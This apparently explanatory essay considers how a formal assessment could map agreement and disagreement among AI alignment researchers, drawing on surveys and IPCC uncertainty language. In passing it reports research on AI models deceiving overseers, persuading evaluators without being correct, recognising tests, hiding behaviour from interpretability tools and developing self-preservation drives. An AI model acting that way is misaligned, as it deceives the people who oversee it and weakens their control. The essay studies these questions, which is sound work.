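# Designing a formal assessment of agreement and disagreement in alignment research

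## What would an assessment of alignment research have to show?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with those intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and its training scores could not have revealed the difference.

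Researchers describe more serious risks with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, sketches one in *Alignment is not solved*. Developers train models by rewarding success, and the models become agentic (able to plan and act on their own), learn to pursue unintended goals that are useful as means to other ends, and become deceptive along the way. Humans would lose control only if people also deployed the system somewhere it had the access and opportunity to do damage. Each step is a separate claim, so a researcher can accept that models will learn to deceive and still expect monitoring to catch them.

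An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave as intended, or to show whether it does. One common method is to train a model on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes it give more of the kinds of answers they rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The method would have looked successful to anyone who judged it by the ratings.

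Researchers disagree about which threat models are realistic and which methods work. Regulators, funders and company boards have to act anyway, and most of them cannot resolve these disagreements by reading the papers. A formal assessment is one way to show them where researchers agree and where they don't.

### What makes a document an assessment

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form useful for decisions. They call an effort formal if an outsider can easily identify the product, the participants and the authority that issued it. This definition covers even a plain summary of research. Alignment needs a narrower one, in which an assessment is a formal, published judgement by a panel of experts on what a body of evidence supports.

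A literature review gathers and summarises studies, and its conclusions are those of its authors alone. Some reviews come close to an assessment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of behaviours that could lead to loss of control. Three of its authors separately rated each study against a fixed list of questions about its validity and settled their differences by majority vote. This procedure is more disciplined than that of most reviews, but the judgement is still that of one team of six.

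An opinion survey records what individuals already believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), for example, surveyed 111 AI experts. Survey respondents need not have read the evidence or heard the other side, and nobody asks them to reconcile their answers. A forecast gives a probability for a specified future event. Its great merit is that someone can score it later, but a number alone leaves out the reasons. A signed statement shows that a group of people were willing to sign the same text, but it shows little about how strongly each of them holds the view and nothing about why others declined to sign.

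An assessment can draw on any of these, but it also has to have people with different views examine the same evidence and state what it supports. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it, and forming scientific consensus, which means general agreement among experts based on accumulated rigorous evidence. Writing before the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI, Bommasani found many mechanisms for producing evidence, a few for synthesizing it, and none for forming consensus. Consensus may be the wrong goal for alignment. A panel that identified precisely where researchers disagree would already give decision makers something they lack, and to do that it would have to distinguish between kinds of disagreement.

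### Where alignment researchers part ways

Some disputes are about facts, in a broad sense that includes forecasts and claims about cause and effect. For example, researchers may disagree about whether penalising a model whenever its written reasoning shows bad intentions stops it from misbehaving or teaches it to hide those intentions. They can at least agree on experiments that would bear on the question.

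There is some evidence that disputes of this sort dominate the public argument about AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into individual premises. They then paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists, found the premises on which each pair diverged, and counted the "root" divergences, those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others. Claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, present-day facts 19.0% and values 11.1%, although present-day facts were 38.6% of all the premises that speakers offered. So the two camps mostly accept the same description of current AI and dispute what it will lead to. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and few of them were discussing particular alignment methods, so these shares may not carry over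 to the research field. The mix also varies by topic (values made up about a third of the divergences on AI companionship), so a panel would have to diagnose the disagreement afresh for each question.

Other disputes come from definitions, including the definition of "alignment" itself. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes three ideals that researchers pursue under that word. Under Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers want it to do, and researchers measure its behaviour on particular tasks. Under Social Judiciousness, researchers look at a deployed system in its social setting and count it as misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers wished, but addicts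 its users, meets the first standard and fails the second. Takeover Avoidance concerns what very capable future systems would optimise for, and whether that would lead them to escape human control.

These aims can conflict. For example, some work reduces hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. A researcher who cares about misinformation would clearly see this as progress, but one who fears takeover may object that it makes models more competent without making their goals safer, and that a better-informed model would also be better at deceiving its overseers.

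Suppose a panel of twenty votes on whether reducing hallucination helps alignment, and splits twelve to eight. Readers would take this for a scientific controversy, even though all twenty might agree on every effect of the technique. A unanimous vote can also mislead. Jha and colleagues note that people with quite different aims support independent testing of AI models, but one may want tests for demographic bias while another wants tests of whether a model can copy itself to new machines. Narrower questions avoid both problems. For example, the paper proposes asking how often measures that reduce hallucination also measurably increase the capabilities a model would need for deception. Researchers with any of the three aims could answer this question and mean the same thing by their answers.

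The paper argues from concepts and examples, so it shows that the aims can conflict but not how often they do. It accepts that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves more than one aim with little downside. It also argues that the disagreement is partly factual, not only about words or wishes. Its reasoning is that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give the danger low priority must mostly think it implausible. Clarifying the definition would then expose a factual dispute about how plausible a takeover is.

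People can agree on definitions and facts but still disagree because their values differ. For example, developers can train a model to flatter its users less, which may mean that it declines to help someone elaborate a pseudoscientific theory. One researcher sees this as protecting vulnerable people, while another thinks it does more serious harm by giving a company the power to overrule its users' convictions. They could agree on exactly what the training does to the model, and no experiment would settle their disagreement. Assessors can only state openly that the choice is one of values and leave it to people with the standing to make it.

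The remaining source of disagreement is what counts as evidence, and in particular how much people can learn about far stronger models from experiments on today's. This may be the hardest disagreement for a panel to handle, because the value of all the other evidence depends on it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, which assumes that lessons from one generation carry over to the next. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but titled an essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. A commenter on the essay replied that the character of today's models is itself evidence about the difficult part, because older predictions held that any artificial intelligence would turn into a ruthless optimiser, and the ones people actually built look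 much more human. The same discussion also includes the opposite view, that nobody can verify a method by trying it on AIs too weak to kill anyone if it fails. All of these people could agree that a test result is accurate and still disagree about how much it shows about stronger models.

Researchers also disagree about standards of proof. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. It accepts that anecdotes are useful for pointing to worst cases, but argues that establishing a behaviour requires replicable tests and a measure of how often it occurs. Someone guarding against a catastrophe may reasonably want to act on weaker evidence. Better experiments will not always resolve this disagreement. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real-world use, and they suggest that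 for the most dangerous behaviours such a study may be impossible to run responsibly. A panel on alignment therefore has to record which standard of evidence each member applies, or it will report disagreements about standards as disagreements about findings.

### Three tests from the study of science advice

Clark and colleagues used case studies of environmental assessments to examine why governments use some assessments and ignore others. They found that influence depended on the whole process of producing a report, whereas they had expected it to depend mainly on the report's content and the links between its writers and users. "Getting the science right" was not enough. Potential users had to find the assessment credible, legitimate and relevant to their decisions.

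*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines the three tests. An assessment is credible to people who think it meets scientific and technical standards. Most users cannot check the science, so they look at who took part and whether the institution behind the assessment has been right before. It is legitimate to people who think the process was fair and took account of their concerns. It is relevant, or "salient" as the literature usually puts it, when its information bears on a choice somebody has to make and arrives in time for it. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model gains little from a finding that alignment is difficult, but a finding on whether the available tests would detect a model hiding its abilities could change the decision.

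Strength on two of the tests does not make up for failure on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for the parties to the biodiversity convention, but they had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The UN's climate panel had a different problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists it included. Fixing one weakness can also create another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful, but critics are also more likely to say that politics has tainted the science. An alignment assessment would face the same problem with staff of AI companies, who often know the systems best but whose presence on a panel would make many outsiders doubt its independence.

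Clark and colleagues describe their aim as exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses, and they think the three qualities are necessary for influence but not sufficient. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies nearly the same three qualities to health advice, calling them quality, relevance and legitimacy, so the framework has been used beyond environmental issues. That makes it a sensible checklist for a designer.

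### What experts believe and what is true

All three tests measure how an assessment looks to its users, and users can trust an assessment that is wrong. Cash and colleagues state that people judge credibility by their own standards, and that different audiences will judge it differently.

Reporting expert belief accurately is a measurement problem. If 70% of alignment researchers doubt that a particular method will work on much stronger models, a good process will produce a figure near 70%. The figure can be wrong if the panel is unrepresentative, the question is ambiguous, or the process discourages people from voicing doubts, but organisers know how to reduce these errors. Whether the method will work is a separate question about AI systems, and the 70% may be mistaken about it. Surveying a thousand researchers instead of fifty measures their opinions more precisely but doesn't correct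 mistakes they share. Alignment researchers have many opportunities to share mistakes because they read the same papers and experiment on the same few families of models.

A careful assessment of published evidence can also mislead. Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence of situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. They rated the claim that models have this ability "weakly implausible" because the strongest study by their criteria found evidence against it, and the two favourable studies could not rule out that models were repeating memorised facts about themselves. The rating would have been "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. Their paper appeared in October 2026 and covered systems available up to mid-2025, but the *International AI Safety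 Report 2026* had already stated in February 2026 that models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

The two documents do not strictly contradict each other. Uuk and colleagues say that their labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, and they warn that such reviews may lag behind the technology. But an official who read "weakly implausible" in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that models seldom detect when someone is testing them would have been badly misinformed, even though the paper followed its own rules. An assessment of alignment research would need to report what its experts believe separately from what the published studies support, and give each finding a date and a list of the systems it covers.

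Users can sometimes check an assessment against events. Cash and colleagues observe that credibility changes over time as people ask whether the scientists got it right. Users will be able to check many claims about alignment methods within a year or two, as new models arrive, but they may not be able to check the most serious threat models this way. Uuk and colleagues caution that in the most severe cases of lost control, people might be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it. For claims about such threats, the only track record anyone could consult beforehand is the panel's record on smaller, nearer-term questions. That record is an imperfect guide, because experts who predict next year's models well may still be wrong about much stronger ones.

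## What do surveys already show about where alignment researchers agree?

Several surveys of AI safety researchers since 2024 support a few modest conclusions. Respondents generally prefer work that tests and monitors AI systems to theoretical work. They seem to worry about catastrophe much more than other AI researchers do, and they are often wrong about what their colleagues believe. Most of these surveys are small, though, and the organisers mainly recruited people who were easy to reach. The organisers also left loose terms undefined and learned little about why people answered as they did.

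### Which research they favour

The survey aimed most directly at alignment researchers is now mainly of historical interest. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) reported the views of about 125 people in spring 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, who ran it, work at AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. They found nearly all respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most respondents were under 30. About 40% had been in the field for at least two years, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

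These researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what models can do and tend to do) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). They were somewhat less keen on adjusting existing kinds of model, for example by training out deception, less keen again on plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and least keen on theoretical work. They generally doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AI reaches broadly human-level abilities, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A researcher could therefore rank interpretability first and still expect it to fail, so a ranking of methods is a poor measure of confidence in them.

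*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) produced a similar ranking using a different method. The organisers divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers in those areas. Only 53 responded, between December 2024 and March 2025, and each rated only the areas they knew. Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact). They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances. The organisers then multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get its score.

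Work on tests for dangerous capabilities took six of the top ten places, and traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. Ratings varied least for work on evaluation, monitoring or detection, and most for work on putting safety mechanisms into practice. Asking about importance and tractability separately revealed a difference that a single question about how promising an area was would have hidden. Eight people rated research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to get a model to reveal what it knows, at 4.25 out of 5 for importance but 3.25 for tractability.

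The scores for individual areas are based on very few ratings. The top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, got its perfect importance score from three people, and 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Respondents may also have favoured their own specialities, but the organisers couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous.

Still, respondents in two surveys with different samples and questions ranked evaluation near the top and theory near the bottom, which makes that broad preference more believable than either survey would alone. This agreement is weaker evidence that evaluation is the best use of effort. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because they can make quick, measurable and prestigious progress there. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a two-year horizon, which would have favoured the same kind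 of work.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

For most statements, Berg and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed and, later, whether they thought the alignment community agreed. Respondents predicted the community's ranking of research directions well, but got other predictions wrong. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did. They also expected the community to see alignment research as incompatible with advancing AI capabilities, a view most respondents rejected. And they underestimated how many in the community expected significant progress on alignment, though not necessarily a solution, before AGI.

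The AGI forecast is now a poor guide to current opinion because AI has advanced so much since 2024. The finding that respondents misjudged their colleagues' views is of more lasting interest, but respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, and Berg and colleagues compared those predictions with the answers of 125 people who had responded to a forum post. If those 125 were unrepresentative, some of the predictions counted as wrong may have been right.

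An earlier survey in a neighbouring field handled this better. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. It defined its population as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. By its count, 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them, about 5%, completed the survey. Defining the population made it possible to check for bias by comparing respondents with members of the field's professional association. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of members, and China for 3% of respondents but 9% of members.

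NLP researchers misjudged each other's views too. A large majority rejected the claim that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents greatly overestimated support for this claim. They also greatly underestimated how many colleagues wanted to draw more on neighbouring sciences. Alignment researchers made nearly the same mistake two years later. More than 55% of AE Studio's respondents wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, but they expected the community to be lukewarm about it.

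Michael and colleagues argue that such errors matter because a young researcher may avoid an important topic for fear that reviewers will dismiss it, and authors may waste effort defending a view that most readers already hold. They quote the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, whose surveys of philosophers inspired theirs, on the possibility that received wisdom reflects "what most people think most people think". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, reports that the field seems more split on many important questions than outsiders may infer. Its author found more opposition to the standard views than expected.

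This is a reason for a formal assessment to count researchers' views instead of asking panel members to describe the state of opinion. Even well-connected researchers may be wrong about whether a consensus exists.

### How safety researchers differ from other AI researchers

Field's 111 respondents came from a pool of 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They rated nine statements drawn from common objections to AI safety, and their answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to believe future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

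The averages below run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
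| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differed most from the other two groups on the off switch, the size of the risk, how far away AGI is and whether current methods could produce it. All three groups rejected the idea that safety work wastes time, and 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also counts the moral status of AIs as an area of agreement, but safety researchers scored a full point higher on it than academics.

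The groups were surprisingly close on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, given how far apart they were on whether people could simply turn off a badly behaved AI. This suggests that they disagree less about what AIs will want than about whether humans could stop them. If so, an assessment panel could concentrate on the second question, but Field's sample is too small to establish this. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, which would be ten people, and probably only seven of them rated the statements, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study. With so few safety researchers, the survey can suggest a gap between them and everyone else, but it reveals almost nothing about disagreements among them.

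Field suggests that some scepticism about the risks comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who doubt the risks may choose not to read about them. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, and their opinions barely changed. Reading one short text is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the hope that better explanations would resolve the disagreement.

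### Who counts as an alignment researcher

A 2026 poll by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) shows how much the choice of experts can matter. CaML is a small organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. It put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, who answered privately on an 11-point scale. It then put the same statements and one more to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes, an average of fewer than a hundred per statement.

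One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to inspect a model's internal workings. Among forum voters, 84% agreed. The panel was almost evenly split, and some members said the answer would depend on the circumstances. One member thought the tools would face serious difficulty only if developers put models under strong training pressure or gave them a lot of influence over training.

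The panel and the forum disagreed most about "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel leaned towards rating extra work on s-risks as more important than extra work on existential risks (+1.2), while forum voters leaned the other way (−1.2).

Howie Lempel objected in the comments to the choice of panel. Lempel counted about five of the 14 panelists as working mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another as working on astronomical suffering, and at least one more as unusually focused on suffering. Lempel wrote that nobody would say close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on such things. CaML had acknowledged the tilt in milder terms at the end of its report. In its reply, CaML accepted the criticism but said it still helped to have panelists who had thought deeply about these subjects.

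Lempel's objection is strong for the s-risk result, since a panel with these members would likely favour s-risk work whatever the rest of the field thought. It matters less for the question about deceptive AIs, where a researcher's concern for animals has no obvious bearing on the answer. On either question, though, 14 people are too few to represent the field.

The other surveys have similar problems. AE Studio reached people who read LessWrong, and O'Brien and colleagues reached authors of papers they had selected as important. There is no agreed list of alignment researchers to compare these samples with. The publication rule that Michael and colleagues used would be hard to copy, because alignment researchers publish much of their work as blog posts and company reports. But even an imperfect rule would let readers see who had been left out, if it were written down in advance.

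### What the questions mean

The best evidence on how question wording affects answers comes from general surveys of AI researchers, which are large enough to test it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, part of a series by the research group AI Impacts. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

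The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents were asked how many years it would take for the task milestone to become 50% likely, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others were asked for the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and their answers implied 34 years.

How worried AI researchers appear to be about extinction can also depend on the question asked. Between 38% and 51% of Grace and colleagues' respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most. In that survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. The largest category,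 malicious use, reached 11%.

These results are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. But their own question reveals only people's main worry, not how likely they think the others are. Relying on either survey alone would distort an assessment, and neither isolates the views of alignment researchers.

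Voters can disagree because a term is vague, just as panelists can disagree because they define "alignment" differently. Forum voters in CaML's poll disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML thinks some of them judged neglect by different standards. Those who agreed that it does tended to compare the attention non-human suffering gets with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed compared it with how much people in general care.

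CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, where forum readers voted, explains words such as "useless" and "role-playing" in footnotes. One commenter still wrote that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions, and another had to change an answer considerably after learning what the organisers meant. The first commenter wanted questions precise enough to publish on a forecasting website. A CaML organiser agreed that the questions needed the right amount of detail but said that clarifying them further might make the polls less accessible.

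Some problems with survey design are easy to fix. CaML couldn't tell whether people who chose the middle of the scale were neutral or had no idea. Michael and colleagues left out the midpoint and let respondents say instead that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer it.

### Why researchers disagree

Few of these surveys collected reasons in a form that anyone could analyse. AE Studio invited written comments, and some respondents complained of poor coordination and a lack of consensus on research strategy. But it had a language model summarise the comments, and readers can't use such a summary to link a person's reasons to their ratings.

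*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides better evidence, although its purpose was to test whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research. To do that, Baig and colleagues first had to measure how often human experts agree. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals, all written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

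Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, where it was 68% across 65 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues' headline figure for human experts is higher, at 77%, because they estimated it on 92 pairs chosen to be clear cases. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A more conventional calculation gave 83% but was possible for only 50 of the pairs. The 53% figure is more relevant to an ordinary choice between two proposals. It may still understate agreement about real research plans, because the proposals in each comparison came from the same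 AI system and answered the same prompt, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. But in 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text and uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt together accounted for 11%.

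More than a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, unclear text or gaps in knowledge, which two people can often sort out in a short conversation. A questionnaire would have recorded these as differences of opinion, along with the disputes about evidence and priorities that a panel would need to report.

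## How do climate assessments state agreement and uncertainty?

Discussion can clear up misreadings among panel members, but they still need a consistent way to state what they agree on and what remains in dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose members are governments, has one of the most elaborate systems for doing this. Since 1988 it has recruited scientists to assess published research on climate change, and it has detailed rules for producing the reports and wording their findings.

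The IPCC's sixth climate assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026). More than 700 selected authors, many other contributors and thousands of expert reviewers produced three main reports, a synthesis and several special reports, totaling about 8,000 pages. The IPCC plans to release the synthesis for the seventh assessment by late 2029.

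### From outline to approved summary

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), preparing a report starts with a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. Governments, accredited observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate the participants, who should include likely users of the report as well as experts with a range of views. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree the scope, schedule and budget.

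Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose the authors and may add experts whom nobody nominated. (The three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it.) Each author team should reflect the range of scientific views, include people from developing countries, aim for gender balance, and mix newcomers with people who worked on earlier reports. The officers must report to governments on how far they achieved this.

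The lead authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They have to identify competing views with significant scientific support and the arguments for each. They reach conclusions by discussion rather than voting, as Bommasani notes, so there is no tally of how many authors favoured each view.

Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who help the authors respond to comments and may not be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. Once the IPCC has accepted the report, it publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so readers can check how the authors answered an objection.

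Governments accept the full chapters of the finished report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without debating each line, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. But governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates can use the approval session to press for wording that suits their governments, although the senior authors advise on whether the summary still fits the chapters. If a chapter no longer matches the approved summary, its authors may change the chapter but must list the changes in writing.

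Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the result. Buck and colleagues observe that countries do not usually question the approved findings in UN climate negotiations. An alignment assessment would benefit greatly from similar acceptance, but it could hardly take eight years to achieve that. The two main reviews take only about four months, so a panel with a narrower subject could keep both and still report reasonably quickly.

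The IPCC has one provision close to a dissent note, which is a published statement by a panel member who does not accept a finding. In its short technical papers, a footnote can record differing views that the text does not adequately reflect. But these views come from comments in the final government review, so the footnote mainly protects governments rather than authors in a minority.

### Evidence, agreement and likelihood

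The IPCC states its main findings in calibrated language, words with fixed meanings. Only the physical scientists used such language in the first assessment, and in the fourth each working group could still choose its own approach (Jessica O'Reilly, in De Pryck and Hulme 2022, *Part IV*). An independent review recommended a common standard in 2010. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues 2010) then set out the scheme used in both the fifth and sixth assessments.

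Under this scheme, authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work give consistent results. Authors separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine combinations, from "limited evidence, low agreement" to "robust evidence, high agreement".

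It is not entirely clear whose agreement the IPCC's scale measures. The IPCC's procedures refer to agreement in the literature, while O'Reilly says the scale measures agreement among experts about the evidence. The difference would matter in alignment research, where one company can publish several of the papers on a question and its critics may never write up their doubts.

Authors can combine the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. The level describes how strongly a finding is supported, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. Confidence should increase with more evidence and more agreement, but they give no formula, and authors may assign different confidence levels to two findings with the same pair of ratings.

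A finding's position in the grid determines whether authors should state a confidence level. With robust evidence and high agreement, they should give either a confidence level or a probability. If only one of the two ratings is at the top of its scale, they should do the same where possible and otherwise report only the grid terms. With limited evidence and low agreement, they should report only the grid terms. The note has no specific rule for the three remaining combinations, such as medium evidence with low agreement. Under the note, authors should also reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and explain why they are presenting such a finding.

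A separate scale covers likelihood, the probability that something has happened or will happen.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea.

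To give the likelihood of an event, authors need some basis for a number, such as statistical analysis, a set of model runs or a formal survey of expert views. Their confidence in the finding should also be high or very high, but they need not state it because the likelihood term implies it. When scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, authors should report the grid terms without a likelihood or confidence level, and explain what the outcome depends on.

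Two other pieces of advice in the note would transfer easily to alignment. Authors should write a "traceable account" for each key finding, describing the evidence, the agreement and the standards they applied. Each author could also write down their own assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Surveys found that alignment researchers often misjudge their colleagues' opinions, so these written assessments would also show the panel whether its members actually agreed.

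### How readers understand the words

Psychologists have tested whether calibrated language conveys the intended probabilities to readers, and found that it does so poorly. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors intended and gave the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. Some saw only the words, some could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each probability term.

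Even among people who could consult the table of official probability ranges, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely within the official 90–100%. A quarter of participants took the term to mean less than 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the official maximum of 10%.

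The problem extends beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's terms to mean something closer to 50% than intended. Most readers understood "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, overall, 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning, rising to 40% when readers saw the numbers. Interpretations may also differ by culture. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the official meanings than British readers did.

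One possible remedy is to redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Americans what the terms meant to them and worked out the ranges that best captured their answers. They then compared these ranges with British and Australian readers' interpretations of IPCC sentences. Between 41% and 50% of interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's own, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table.

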